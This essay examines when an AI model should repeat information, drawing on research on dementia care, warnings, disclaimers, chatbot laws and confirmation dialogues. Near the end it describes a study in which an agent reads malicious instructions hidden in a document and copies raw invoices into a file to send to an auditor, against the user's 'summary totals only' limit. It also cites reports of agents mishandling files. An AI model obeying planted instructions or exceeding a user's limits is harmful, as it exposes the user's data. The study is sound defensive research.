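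Comprehension improved after either kind of repeat, but slow speech didn't help the patients. The researchers attributed the results to the patients' loss of working memory. This may be because a slow sentence makes a listener hold its beginning in mind for longer, while a repeat lets her hear the beginning again.

The experiment gives carers little reason to insist on the same words, though 15 patients are too few to show that rewording a sentence works as well as repeating it exactly. The experiment also tested understanding of single spoken sentences, whereas a patient can reread an answer on a screen.

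Studies of everyday dementia care mostly suggest that restatement helps. In interviews for *The facilitators of communication with people with dementia in a care setting*, healthcare workers described repeating instructions, often in different words. *An Automated Approach to Examining Conversational Dynamics* (2015) used software to measure how much people with dementia took up the content of what their carers had just said. They engaged more after carers rephrased something, and less after a brief acknowledgement such as "mm-hm". Part of this difference comes from the method, because "mm-hm" has no content to take up.

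A person with dementia may ask the same question several times. It's better for an assistant to repeat the same answer each time, such as "Your appointment is on Tuesday." An assistant that avoids repeating itself might add "As I said earlier," which points out that the person has forgotten.

### Repeating without talking down

Younger people often change how they speak to older ones. They may slow down, raise their pitch, use simple sentences, repeat themselves, call the listener "dear" and say "we" when they mean "you". Researchers call this elderspeak, and many older people find it patronising. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which elderspeak doubled the likelihood that people with dementia would resist care.

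Repetition is among the more useful features of elderspeak. In experiments published in 1999, Kemper and Harden tested these features separately by measuring how well older adults followed spoken directions. Elaborating on the meaning and using fewer subordinate clauses improved their performance. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch didn't, and they left listeners feeling that communication was worse. García counts repetition and longer explanations among the elaborations that can help.

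It is easy to confuse short sentences with fewer clauses. A listener who hears "The leaflet, which came with the capsules, is in the drawer" has to keep the leaflet in mind while she takes in where it came from. "The leaflet came with the capsules. It is in the drawer" has the same number of words but doesn't require this.

*Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and found conflicting results on how elderspeak affects comprehension, partly because researchers defined it differently. García mentions studies in which slower speech did help. This disagreement matters mainly for voice assistants.

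Older people seem to object to the tone and forms of address in elderspeak. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed two videos of the same care scene to 45 patients, who were 82 on average and had no dementia. In one video the nurse spoke neutrally, and in the other she used endearments, exaggerated speech and questions such as "Have we taken our tablets yet?" Forty of the 45 preferred the neutral version. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that they would feel disrespected was 1.2 for neutral speech and 4.0 for elderspeak.

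Neither video tested repetition, so the result isn't evidence that patients dislike hearing things again. *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) used 11 features to classify recordings of nurses, and repetition wasn't one of them either.

García argues that speech becomes patronising through a combination of features more than through any one of them. "Stay upright for 30 minutes after the capsule" can probably appear twice in an answer without giving offence, while "Remember, sweetie, we're just staying upright for our 30 minutes!" is patronising even if it appears only once.

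Even well-worded help can be unwelcome if the person doesn't need it. García suggests that repeated prompts can support people with severe dementia but may be counterproductive at an earlier stage. Age alone is a poor guide to whether someone needs help. *Elderspeak*, from the University of Kansas and written with Kemper, describes experiments in which young speakers giving map directions to older listeners used elderspeak even though the listeners showed no sign of difficulty. The listeners found the right places on the map but worried afterwards that they had misunderstood. An assistant that repeats everything because a user mentions being 80 could undermine her confidence in the same way.

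### Listening through a screen reader

A sighted reader can recognise a repeat at a glance and skip it, but a screen-reader user has to hear enough of the sentence to recognise it. Suppose every reply in a conversation opens with a 20-word echo of her question. At 300 words a minute, each echo takes four seconds, or a minute over 15 replies. The total is small, but starting with the answer would avoid a delay in every reply.

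The position of a closing summary matters less because screen reader users can jump between headings. They can go straight to a section called "Summary" or stop listening when they reach it. A restatement in the middle of a paragraph is harder to avoid.

Many shopping pages also repeat links, with a product's picture and name linking separately to the same place. Someone using a screen reader to move through 25 products hears 50 links, and can't tell by listening whether the second link in each pair leads somewhere new. If each extra link takes two seconds, she loses 50 seconds. A developer can fix this by putting the picture and the name in one link and leaving the picture's description empty, so the screen reader skips the picture. An assistant that links to the same source after every sentence creates a similar problem. It could often link to the source once per paragraph instead.

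A picture description can be redundant for one reader and the only source of information for another. A sentence describing a clear diagram of blood flow may distract a sighted student, as Chandler and Sweller found, but a blind student needs it to use the diagram. W3C therefore asks that any information in graphics also be available as text. An assistant can serve both students by putting the description in the image's alt text, which screen readers can access and sighted readers normally don't see. If the caption or the next paragraph already gives the information, the alt text only needs to identify the picture, or can be empty.

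Reading an answer aloud while showing its text raises the same conflict. It probably won't help most fluent readers learn more, but W3C says some people with learning disabilities need both the speech and the text, with each word or phrase highlighted as it is spoken. W3C recommends offering this as a setting.

Chatbots can also let users choose how long an answer is. *Recommendation 4.2.4* from MITRE, an American research organisation, advises keeping chatbot messages as short as possible, letting screen readers skip long ones and perhaps offering a "tell me more" button. W3C's pattern on simplification also suggests letting users choose less text or simpler text. With controls like these, a chatbot can offer a second explanation without making everybody listen to it.

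### A recipe read aloud

Voice assistant users face a problem similar to that of screen-reader users, often without headings or a keyboard to navigate with. They can't look back at what they missed, which is a reason to repeat important details. But repetition also makes them wait longer for the next instruction.

Suppose she is cooking salmon and the assistant reads her this recipe, one step at a time:

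1. Heat the oven to 200 degrees.
2. Mix two tablespoons of honey with one tablespoon of soy sauce.
3. Brush half of it over the salmon and bake for twelve minutes.
4. Brush on the rest and serve.

By step 4 she has been waiting for twelve minutes, and may wonder, "The rest of what?" The assistant could name the honey mixture in steps 3 and 4, so that the last step becomes "Brush the rest of the honey mixture over the salmon and serve." It could also announce "Step 4 of 4", since W3C recommends telling users how many steps they have completed and how many remain. Or it could recite all the earlier steps before each new one. At 150 words a minute, the options compare as follows:

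| How the assistant reads the recipe | Total words | Total speaking time | Delay before the new instruction in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 35 | 14 seconds | None |
| Naming the honey mixture | 43 | 17 seconds | None |
| Naming the mixture and numbering the steps | 59 | 24 seconds | 2 seconds |
| As written, with all earlier steps first | 87 | 35 seconds | 12 seconds |

Naming the mixture adds three seconds to the whole recipe and answers the question the cook is most likely to have. Reciting the earlier steps makes her stand over hot salmon for 12 seconds while she hears instructions she has already followed, such as heating the oven. Repeating every earlier step each time also takes much longer as recipes grow, since four steps require 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 readings and ten steps require 55.

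The oven is already set and she has mixed the honey and soy sauce, so the assistant doesn't need to repeat the temperature or the amounts. OpenAI's former rule against redundancy in voice conversations would rightly discourage repeating everything, but it wouldn't help a model recognize that "the rest" needs an explanation.

Putting information in a better order can sometimes make repeating it unnecessary. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026), a draft that covers AI voice assistants, compares two ways of wording a telephone menu. "Press 1 for the help desk" makes callers remember the number while they work out whether they want the help desk. "For the help desk, press 1", with a pause in the middle, lets them decide first. Speech Technology's *Voice Should Be User Friendly to All Users* relays advice to put important things first or, failing that, last. Step 3 of the recipe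 already follows this advice by ending with the number she needs for the timer.

She should also be able to say "repeat that" at any point, though a screen showing the current step would make many of these requests unnecessary.

W3C also describes prompts that adapt to the user. If someone takes a long time to respond, the system gives a longer explanation in simpler words, while experienced users hear the short version. According to the draft, its suggestions have improved voice systems for the general population, but researchers have tested only some of them with people who have cognitive disabilities. Pauses are also ambiguous, since a cook who says nothing for two minutes may be confused by step 2 or may be looking for the honey.

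## When should a safety-critical instruction or warning be repeated?

Repetition is more valuable for safety information than for most other kinds. A patient who forgets how to take a medicine may come to harm, and she may not know that she has forgotten anything, whereas a cook who misses a step can ask to hear it again and usually risks only a spoiled dinner. But people also learn to ignore a warning they see too often.

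### How much medical advice patients forget

In 2003 Roy Kessels of Utrecht University published a paper on why patients forget what doctors tell them. According to HealthDay's *Don't Forget What the Doctor Tells You* (2003), patients forget as much as 80% of the information as soon as they leave the clinic, and nearly half of what they do remember is wrong. At worst, then, a patient correctly remembers about a tenth of what the doctor said.

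Most patients probably do better than that. *Communication and patient participation influencing patient recall of treatment discussions* reports that people immediately forget 40% to 80% of what they are told, and *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice* could not confirm even that range. The patients in that second study each had a single health problem, which made the advice simpler. Still, a doctor who gave four instructions could be almost certain that the patient would forget one or two.

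Patients are much less likely to remember all the advice they hear when there is more of it. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* summarises early research by Ley, in which 81.8% of patients who heard two statements remembered both, but only 3.0% of those who heard seven or more remembered them all. If patients had an independent 90% chance of remembering each statement, which roughly fits the result for two, about half would remember all seven. The chance for each statement would have to fall to about 60% for only 3% to remember all seven.

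Extra statements seem to make the others harder to remember, although patients who hear more statements may also be sicker or more worried. A doctor who adds a trivial caution may make the patient less likely to remember an important one.

Patients don't reliably remember the most serious information either. *Informed Consent Prior to Coronary Angiography in a Real World Scenario* tested patients about to have an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They remembered minor complications better than life-threatening ones, and fewer than half knew about obvious risks such as bleeding. Half of the patients had had the procedure before, so many had presumably heard the risks at least twice.

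### Pictures, recordings and teach-back

Ley also found that people tend to remember best what they hear first, so it makes sense to begin with the most important instruction. Pictures can help much more. HIFA's *Health literacy* (2023), which quotes Kessels at length, gives recall as 80% for instructions with pictures and 14% for spoken instructions alone. The gap is so large that it probably depends on the particular pictures and instructions, but it suggests that presenting an instruction in a second form can help more than saying it again.

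Patients can also take home an audio recording of the consultation. *Measuring recall of medical information in non‐English‐speaking people with cancer* cites several systematic reviews suggesting that such recordings improve patients' memory of what was said. Patients can choose what to replay and when, but they may skip a part they think they already understand.

In teach-back, the patient explains the advice in her own words, and the clinician goes over only the parts she got wrong. This can reveal a misunderstanding the patient isn't aware of. She can repeat "upright" correctly while thinking it means "on your feet", but the mistake is more likely to show if she describes what she'll do after taking the capsule.

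The evidence on whether teach-back improves knowledge is mixed. *Teach-back*, a systematic review by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), cites earlier findings that teach-back improves patients' knowledge and their ability to look after themselves. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* describes a recent meta-analysis of studies with adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The meta-analysis did find that people became more confident and followed health advice better, but the certainty of these findings was low or very low. Studies also define teach-back differently, and some combine it with pictures, demonstrations or follow-up calls.

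It is even harder to tell whether teach-back keeps people healthier. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* covers several hospital programmes that included it. The share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2% in a heart-failure programme, and from 25.8% to 12.0% among patients who had had heart bypass surgery. But these programmes also changed other things, such as discharge planning and follow-up, and few of the studies were randomised trials, so teach-back may have contributed only a little.

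White and colleagues studied teach-back in 276 people with heart failure. According to *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, patients who spent longer learning about their condition remembered significantly more, but those who answered the teach-back questions correctly weren't reliably less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Heart failure can get worse even in someone who remembers every instruction, so better recall might help more with a short course of antibiotics.

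In a 2019 study that the same review describes, junior doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

An assistant could easily check understanding more often. Before the woman takes her ten o'clock capsule, it could ask, "When will you be able to lie down?" If she says half past ten, it doesn't need to repeat the instruction, but if she says straight away, it can explain what she misunderstood. Answering takes effort, though, so an assistant should save these questions for instructions where a mistake could do real harm.

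### Where to put a warning

When an assistant can't check what the reader understood, it can give an important warning twice in case the reader misses it once. The reader may need to notice only one of the warnings, whereas the receiver of the three-copy message at the start needed two correct copies for a majority vote.

Suppose that 30% of readers skip the opening of an answer and 10% overlook a warning printed in the step where the danger arises:

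| Where the warning appears | Readers who miss it |
|---|---|
| Once in the opening | 30% |
| Three times in the opening | 30% |
| Once at the dangerous step | 10% |
| Once in each place | 3% |

Three copies in the opening are no better than one, because the same people skip all three. The last figure is 0.3 × 0.1, which is correct only if skipping the opening doesn't make someone more likely to overlook the step. Some people skim everything, so the true figure would be higher, though never above 10%.

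A warning placed at the relevant step also reaches readers when they can act on it. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that people open a chart with a specific goal, and updating the patient's resuscitation instructions isn't a priority at that moment. The same alert might work better when the clinician is reviewing the patient's care plan, though these self-reports don't show how much better.

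Some warnings need to come first. If someone has to buy gloves or turn off the electricity, she needs to know before she starts. If an early step can't be undone, she needs to know before taking it about any danger it will create later.

### How people stop noticing warnings

Extra warnings can backfire through habituation, which means that people respond less to a signal as they see it repeatedly. A person looks at a new warning because she doesn't know what it is. If nothing bad happens, she remembers it as harmless, and the next time she recognises it sooner and pays less attention. After enough repeats, she recognises it by its shape or position and dismisses it without reading it, so she may not notice if the words change.

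Habituation to a repeated warning can begin almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling with further ones. The researchers then designed a warning that looked different each time. People habituated to it substantially less in two experiments, one using brain scans and the other tracking mouse movements.

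The advantage also lasted beyond a single session. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed people for five days. Attention fell over the week, though it partly recovered between days, and the changing warnings held attention better throughout. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, added a three-week experiment with the permission warnings people see when installing phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings changed their appearance.

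An assistant that applied this idea by rewording each warning could confuse language learners, who may think a new word refers to a new thing. It would be safer to keep the key terms and change the layout or the rest of the sentence.

### What happened with repeated alerts in clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

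The study compared two explanations for alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many. Clinicians might be overloaded and unable to pick out the useful alerts, or they might have become desensitised to alerts they had seen before. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might be enough to counter desensitisation.

Ancker and colleagues found more support for overload. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

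The first of these figures suggests that a clinic can have too many reminders even if every one is useful. Suppose clinicians accept a reminder 40% of the time when it's the only one, and each extra reminder cuts that chance by 30%:

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each one | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
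| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

Adding a fourth reminder lowers the total number of reminders that clinicians act on. The chance that they act on the most important reminder falls well before that, halving between the first row and the third.

This calculation assumes the 30% is a causal effect, which the study couldn't establish. Patients with complicated problems trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time to deal with them. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repeats, rather than result from them, because a reminder is likely to appear again if the clinician didn't accept it the first time.

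Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign of simple desensitisation, as acceptance didn't decline over time. In an earlier study they cite, however, doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Perhaps a vaccination reminder stays useful because it concerns a different patient each time, while a security warning usually contains nothing new for the user. If so, an assistant should worry more about how often a sentence is relevant than about how often it uses it.

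Other research on hospital alerts is also discouraging. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices that track vital signs such as pulse and breathing. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some nurses ignored the alarms or turned them off. However, many of these alarms were false, and a false alarm is worse than a true warning that someone has already read.

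One possible remedy is to rank alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt people. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that individual hospitals can do this, and can also use software that learns which alerts to suppress. But such software could stop showing allergy alerts to a doctor who always dismisses them, including one that matters.

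### Disclaimers in AI answers

Language models included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model isn't a doctor, in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 but in only 0.97% in 2025, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025).

The researchers consider missing disclaimers a safety problem. They argue that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, and that people may overestimate a model's reliability if it gives no disclaimer (Morton, *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*). Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, told O'Donnell that people already tend to trust AI too much on health questions (*AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*). He thinks companies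 may be dropping disclaimers to increase trust and use.

But Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers without testing whether users noticed them. The research on security warnings gives some reason to doubt that they do, because a sentence repeated word for word in every medical answer is easy to recognise and skip. A permanent notice at the bottom of the screen is even easier to ignore. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people from treating a chatbot as if it were human, and suggests that even better-designed interventions might fail.

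A warning is more likely to be useful if it is about the particular answer. If someone sends a photo of a mole, the model can say, "I can't rule out cancer from a photo, so ask a doctor to examine it this week." That tells the user what the model can't do and what to do about it, whereas "I am not a doctor" tells them neither and is probably something they already knew.

### Reminding children that a chatbot is AI

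California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to repeat a disclaimer to some users. These chatbots can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". A California State Assembly analysis says that an earlier draft would have reminded all users that the chatbot wasn't human, at the start and every three hours.

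The current rule is about to end. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe as a substantial expansion of the requirements. It repeals the three-hour reminder on 1 January 2027, but its own rules on reminders don't start until July:

| Period | Recurring reminders that California requires for children |
|---|---|
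| Until 31 December 2026 | At least every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors |
| 1 January to 30 June 2027 | None |
| From 1 July 2027 | A notice that the chatbot is AI, repeated periodically in long conversations, and reminders about usage |

A separate bill would have kept the three-hour reminder, but the Assembly set it aside on 30 August (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026). Chatbots must still identify themselves as artificial whenever a reasonable person might think they are human.

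The new law relies less on a fixed interval between reminders. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow children must use wording and a format that suit children, and must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features. A child's session will end after one hour by default, so a reminder every three hours would not appear unless a parent changed the limit.

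*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that could give lawmakers some support for these notices. People revealed more about themselves to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when the researchers led them to believe it was human. So it matters whether people know what they're talking to, which is a reason to tell them once, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether to tell them again.

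Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeatedly reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may do little good. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying it would be a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda* (2026) likewise describes users who know that a chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it, so repeating that fact tells them nothing new.

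Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could even make it more appealing. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people may confide in a chatbot, and become attached to it, because they believe something that isn't human won't judge or tease them. The two researchers also worry that reminders could further distress people who are already isolated. A lonely teenager who has just described a bad day might read "I'm not human" as a rejection.

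These objections are plausible, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo didn't test them experimentally. They call for research into the best way to give reminders (Michigan State University, 2026). People can also know something without having it in mind, as Walker pointed out, so a reminder might still help a child who is about to follow a chatbot's advice on something serious.

The advice to take a break is easier to defend. A child who knows she's talking to a machine may not notice that she has been doing it for three hours. An operator could test the two messages separately, and might find that "You've been chatting since four o'clock" works better without the reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

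### Five cautions or one warning

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to remove mould and limescale from his shower, and it replies:

Cleaning products can be dangerous, so please be careful.

1. Open the window. Always put safety first.
2. Wipe diluted bleach over the mould and leave it for ten minutes. Follow the instructions on all products.
3. Rinse the tiles.
4. Spray vinegar on the limescale and scrub. Use chemicals responsibly.
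5. Rinse again. If in doubt, consult a professional.

The five cautions take up 28 of the answer's 55 words, and none of them mentions the main danger. Bleach reacts with vinegar to produce chlorine, a poisonous gas, and step 4 has him spraying vinegar on tiles that may still have bleach on them. A better answer would be:

Bleach and vinegar make a poisonous gas when they mix, so use them on different days.

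1. Open the window.
2. Wipe diluted bleach over the mould and leave it for ten minutes.
3. Rinse the tiles and your sponge thoroughly, then stop for the day.
4. The next day, open the window again. Rinse again if you smell bleach. With vinegar, it makes poisonous gas. Then spray vinegar on the limescale and scrub.
5. Rinse again.

The two warnings still total 28 words. He needs the first one at the start because he may have planned to finish the job in an afternoon or keep both liquids in the same bucket. By step 4, he may have forgotten it overnight, or he may have scrolled straight to that step. The second warning repeats the reason and adds a check he can do right then.

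Separating the steps by a day probably protects him more than either warning does, since it helps even if he reads neither. The assistant could remove the danger by replacing the bleach with a mould remover that is safe to use with vinegar, and then it wouldn't need to repeat a warning.

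## When should an assistant repeat the user's request back?

Repeating a user's request can expose a misunderstanding or show that the assistant is paying attention, but it can also just fill space. If someone asks a voice assistant for a flight to Boston and hears "Looking for flights to Austin," they learn of the mistake in time to fix it. The repetition probably doesn't help if they type the request and the assistant replies, "You'd like to fly to Boston!"

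### Read-back between pilots and controllers

Air traffic control relies on read-back, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction and the controller corrects any difference. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on software that monitors these exchanges, describes a controller telling flight CCA 118 to turn right to a heading of 330 degrees. The pilot reads back "turn right 30" and gives the flight number as 1118. In another example, the read-back counts as correct even though the pilot drops several of the controller's words, because it keeps the altitude, the type of approach, the runway and the flight number.

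Read-back errors can be rare. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of recordings from the Kansas City control centre. Controllers gave 1,169 instructions and clearances, and pilots read back nine of them wrongly (0.77%). Eight of the errors involved a radio frequency and one an altitude. Controllers corrected seven and missed two, so about one instruction in 585 ended with an uncorrected error, compared with one in 130 if nobody had been checking.

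A similar study in 1993 found almost the same error rate, 0.76%, and controllers missed 11% of the errors. Nine errors are too few to show how reliably controllers catch them, since the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. Error rates can also be much higher in other kinds of airspace.

Hospitals use the same cycle, often called closed-loop communication. A doctor asks for a dose, the nurse repeats it, and the doctor confirms it. I-PASS, a method for handing over patients between shifts, includes a version of this. Amy Starmer and her team developed it, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists its five parts. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what could go wrong and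 what to do if it does. In the fifth part, the incoming doctor summarises what the outgoing doctor said.

In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported that introducing I-PASS among trainee doctors was associated with 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable injuries and other harms (as *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* recounts). But hospitals introduced all five parts together, along with other measures to get doctors to use them, so it's unclear how much the incoming doctor's summary contributed.

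When a pilot repeats a controller's instruction, the controller can check whether it was garbled over the radio. Repeating a request word for word can likewise reveal that a voice assistant misheard it. A typed message arrives intact, so repeating it verbatim can't reveal that the assistant misunderstood. If a user types "delete the old drafts", the assistant can repeat those words perfectly while planning to delete the wrong files.

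### How much evidence is enough?

Clark and Brennan use the term "grounding" for the process by which a remark becomes common ground. How much evidence of understanding this takes depends on the purpose of the conversation. In a casual one, a nod or an "uh huh" may be enough.

A relevant reply is also good evidence of how the listener understood the speaker. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, Groucho Marx says, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico asks where he should meet him. His question exposes the misunderstanding without repeating anything. An assistant that answers "Jupiter" shows that it understood a question about the largest planet. Repeating the question first adds no evidence, and YapBench reasonably counts it as excess.

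People repeat things differently depending on what could go wrong. For numbers, names and addresses, they tend to repeat the exact words. In a call that Clark and Brennan quote, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place and hears "forty-one" back, so he corrects it. To check who or what somebody means, people often use a different description. When one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. Repeating the original description wouldn't have shown whether they had the same man in mind.

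Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort to understand each other. A speaker may therefore give a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because planning a perfect one would take longer. An assistant can do something similar by answering the most likely version of a question and stating its assumption. If the answer begins "For an adult passport, the fee is...", a parent asking about a child's passport can see at once that the assumption is wrong, and everyone else reads only four extra words.

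### Asking outright or in passing

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone lines, have long had to choose between two ways of confirming what a user said. In explicit confirmation, the system asks directly, "You want to fly to Boston, correct?" In implicit confirmation, the system includes the information in its next question, such as "When do you want to fly to Boston?"

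*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) compared callers' responses to both. Twenty people made six enquiries each to two Dutch train timetable systems, which misheard them or made a wrong assumption in about a third of the exchanges the researchers analysed.

| Type of confirmation | Words in reply when the system was right | Words in reply when it was wrong | Callers who said nothing when it was wrong |
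|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.6% |
| Implicit | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10.3% |

Explicit confirmation adds a question and an answer every time, even when the system is right. Implicit confirmation avoids that, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. If the system has misheard the city, a caller who hears "When do you want to fly to Austin?" has to ignore the question about time and object to the city. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers, warns that users may not notice the error or may not know how to correct it.

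The study by Krahmer and colleagues can't show how often that happens, because they left out cases in which a caller accepted a wrong result. This matters a lot for the choice. Suppose that an explicit question takes 4 seconds, and that correcting a mistake takes another 6 seconds after an explicit question and 16 after an implicit one. If the system is wrong with probability *p*, the average costs in seconds are

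explicit: 4 + 6*p*

implicit: 16*p*

Implicit confirmation is then faster unless the system is wrong more than 40% of the time. But suppose callers overlook one implicit mistake in ten and lose an hour each time they do. The average time implicit confirmation adds then rises to (0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 3,600)*p*, or about 374*p*, seconds. If callers always notice a mistake in an explicit question, explicit confirmation is faster on average whenever the system is wrong more than about 1% of the time.

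Krahmer and colleagues suggest that a system use implicit confirmation while the conversation is going well and switch to explicit confirmation after signs of trouble, such as long replies or corrections. They cite Levow's finding that a system misheard callers 16% of the time after getting the previous remark right, but 44% of the time after getting it wrong, probably because annoyed or worried callers over-pronounce their words.

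In *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004), people preferred a single confirmation at the end when the system had made no errors, and explicit confirmations when it had. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) found that repeating one type of question annoys people.

Speech recognition is much better than it was in 1999, so a voice assistant needs fewer confirmations than these systems did. But the same arithmetic applies when an assistant hears the words correctly and misunderstands them, as it can with an ambiguous phrase like "next Friday."

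### Making someone feel heard

Counsellors often learn reflective listening, which means restating what a person has said or seems to feel. Suppose a user writes, "I prepared for that interview for two months, and they cancelled it the night before." An assistant could reply, "They cancelled your interview the night before," but that only shows it received the message. "Two months of work, and you never got to show them any of it" is a better reflection because it suggests why the cancellation might hurt. If that interpretation is wrong, the user can correct it.

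Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they realised a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in that study felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the messages were labelled correctly. That comparison is the relevant one for most chatbots, whose users know they are talking to AI.

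Later research has mostly complicated this result. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI wrote every response but some were labelled as human. People rated the responses labelled as human as more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. As its title suggests, people tend to choose empathy from a human even though they rate the AI's responses more highly. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that other studies have found social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate.

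None of these findings isolates the effect of restating what someone said. The AI messages may have worked because they were warm, or because they didn't rush to give advice. The findings therefore give an assistant some reason to respond to the feeling in a distressed user's message, but very little reason to begin every answer by paraphrasing the question, including practical questions such as how to convert a file to PDF.

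Repeating the request can also fill a delay. Clark and Brennan point out that on the telephone, even a short delay can make the other person seem to have left the conversation. A voice assistant that needs five seconds to search can say "Checking flights to Boston on Friday", which explains the wait and serves as an implicit confirmation. In a text chat, a progress indicator can explain the wait without adding a sentence to the answer.

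### Before an agent deletes files or sends money

Mistakes can do more harm when the assistant is an agent, meaning it can take actions through other software. Suppose a user says, "Delete the old photos from my trip folder." The agent could ask, "You want me to delete the old photos from your trip folder, correct?" The user would say yes no matter how the agent had interpreted "old."

If a user asks an agent to delete her old photos, asking "Permanently delete 412 photos taken before 2024? 38 of them have no backup" would be more useful than repeating her request. She can then see how the agent interpreted "old" and what will happen if it's wrong. If she says "Pay Sam back for dinner", the agent should state the amount, the full name on the account, and whether she can cancel the payment.

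Many agents ask less helpful questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. These prompts showed the command the agent proposed to run instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

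*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better permission prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A document the agent reads contains malicious instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoices into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only this step hides the problem.

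Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
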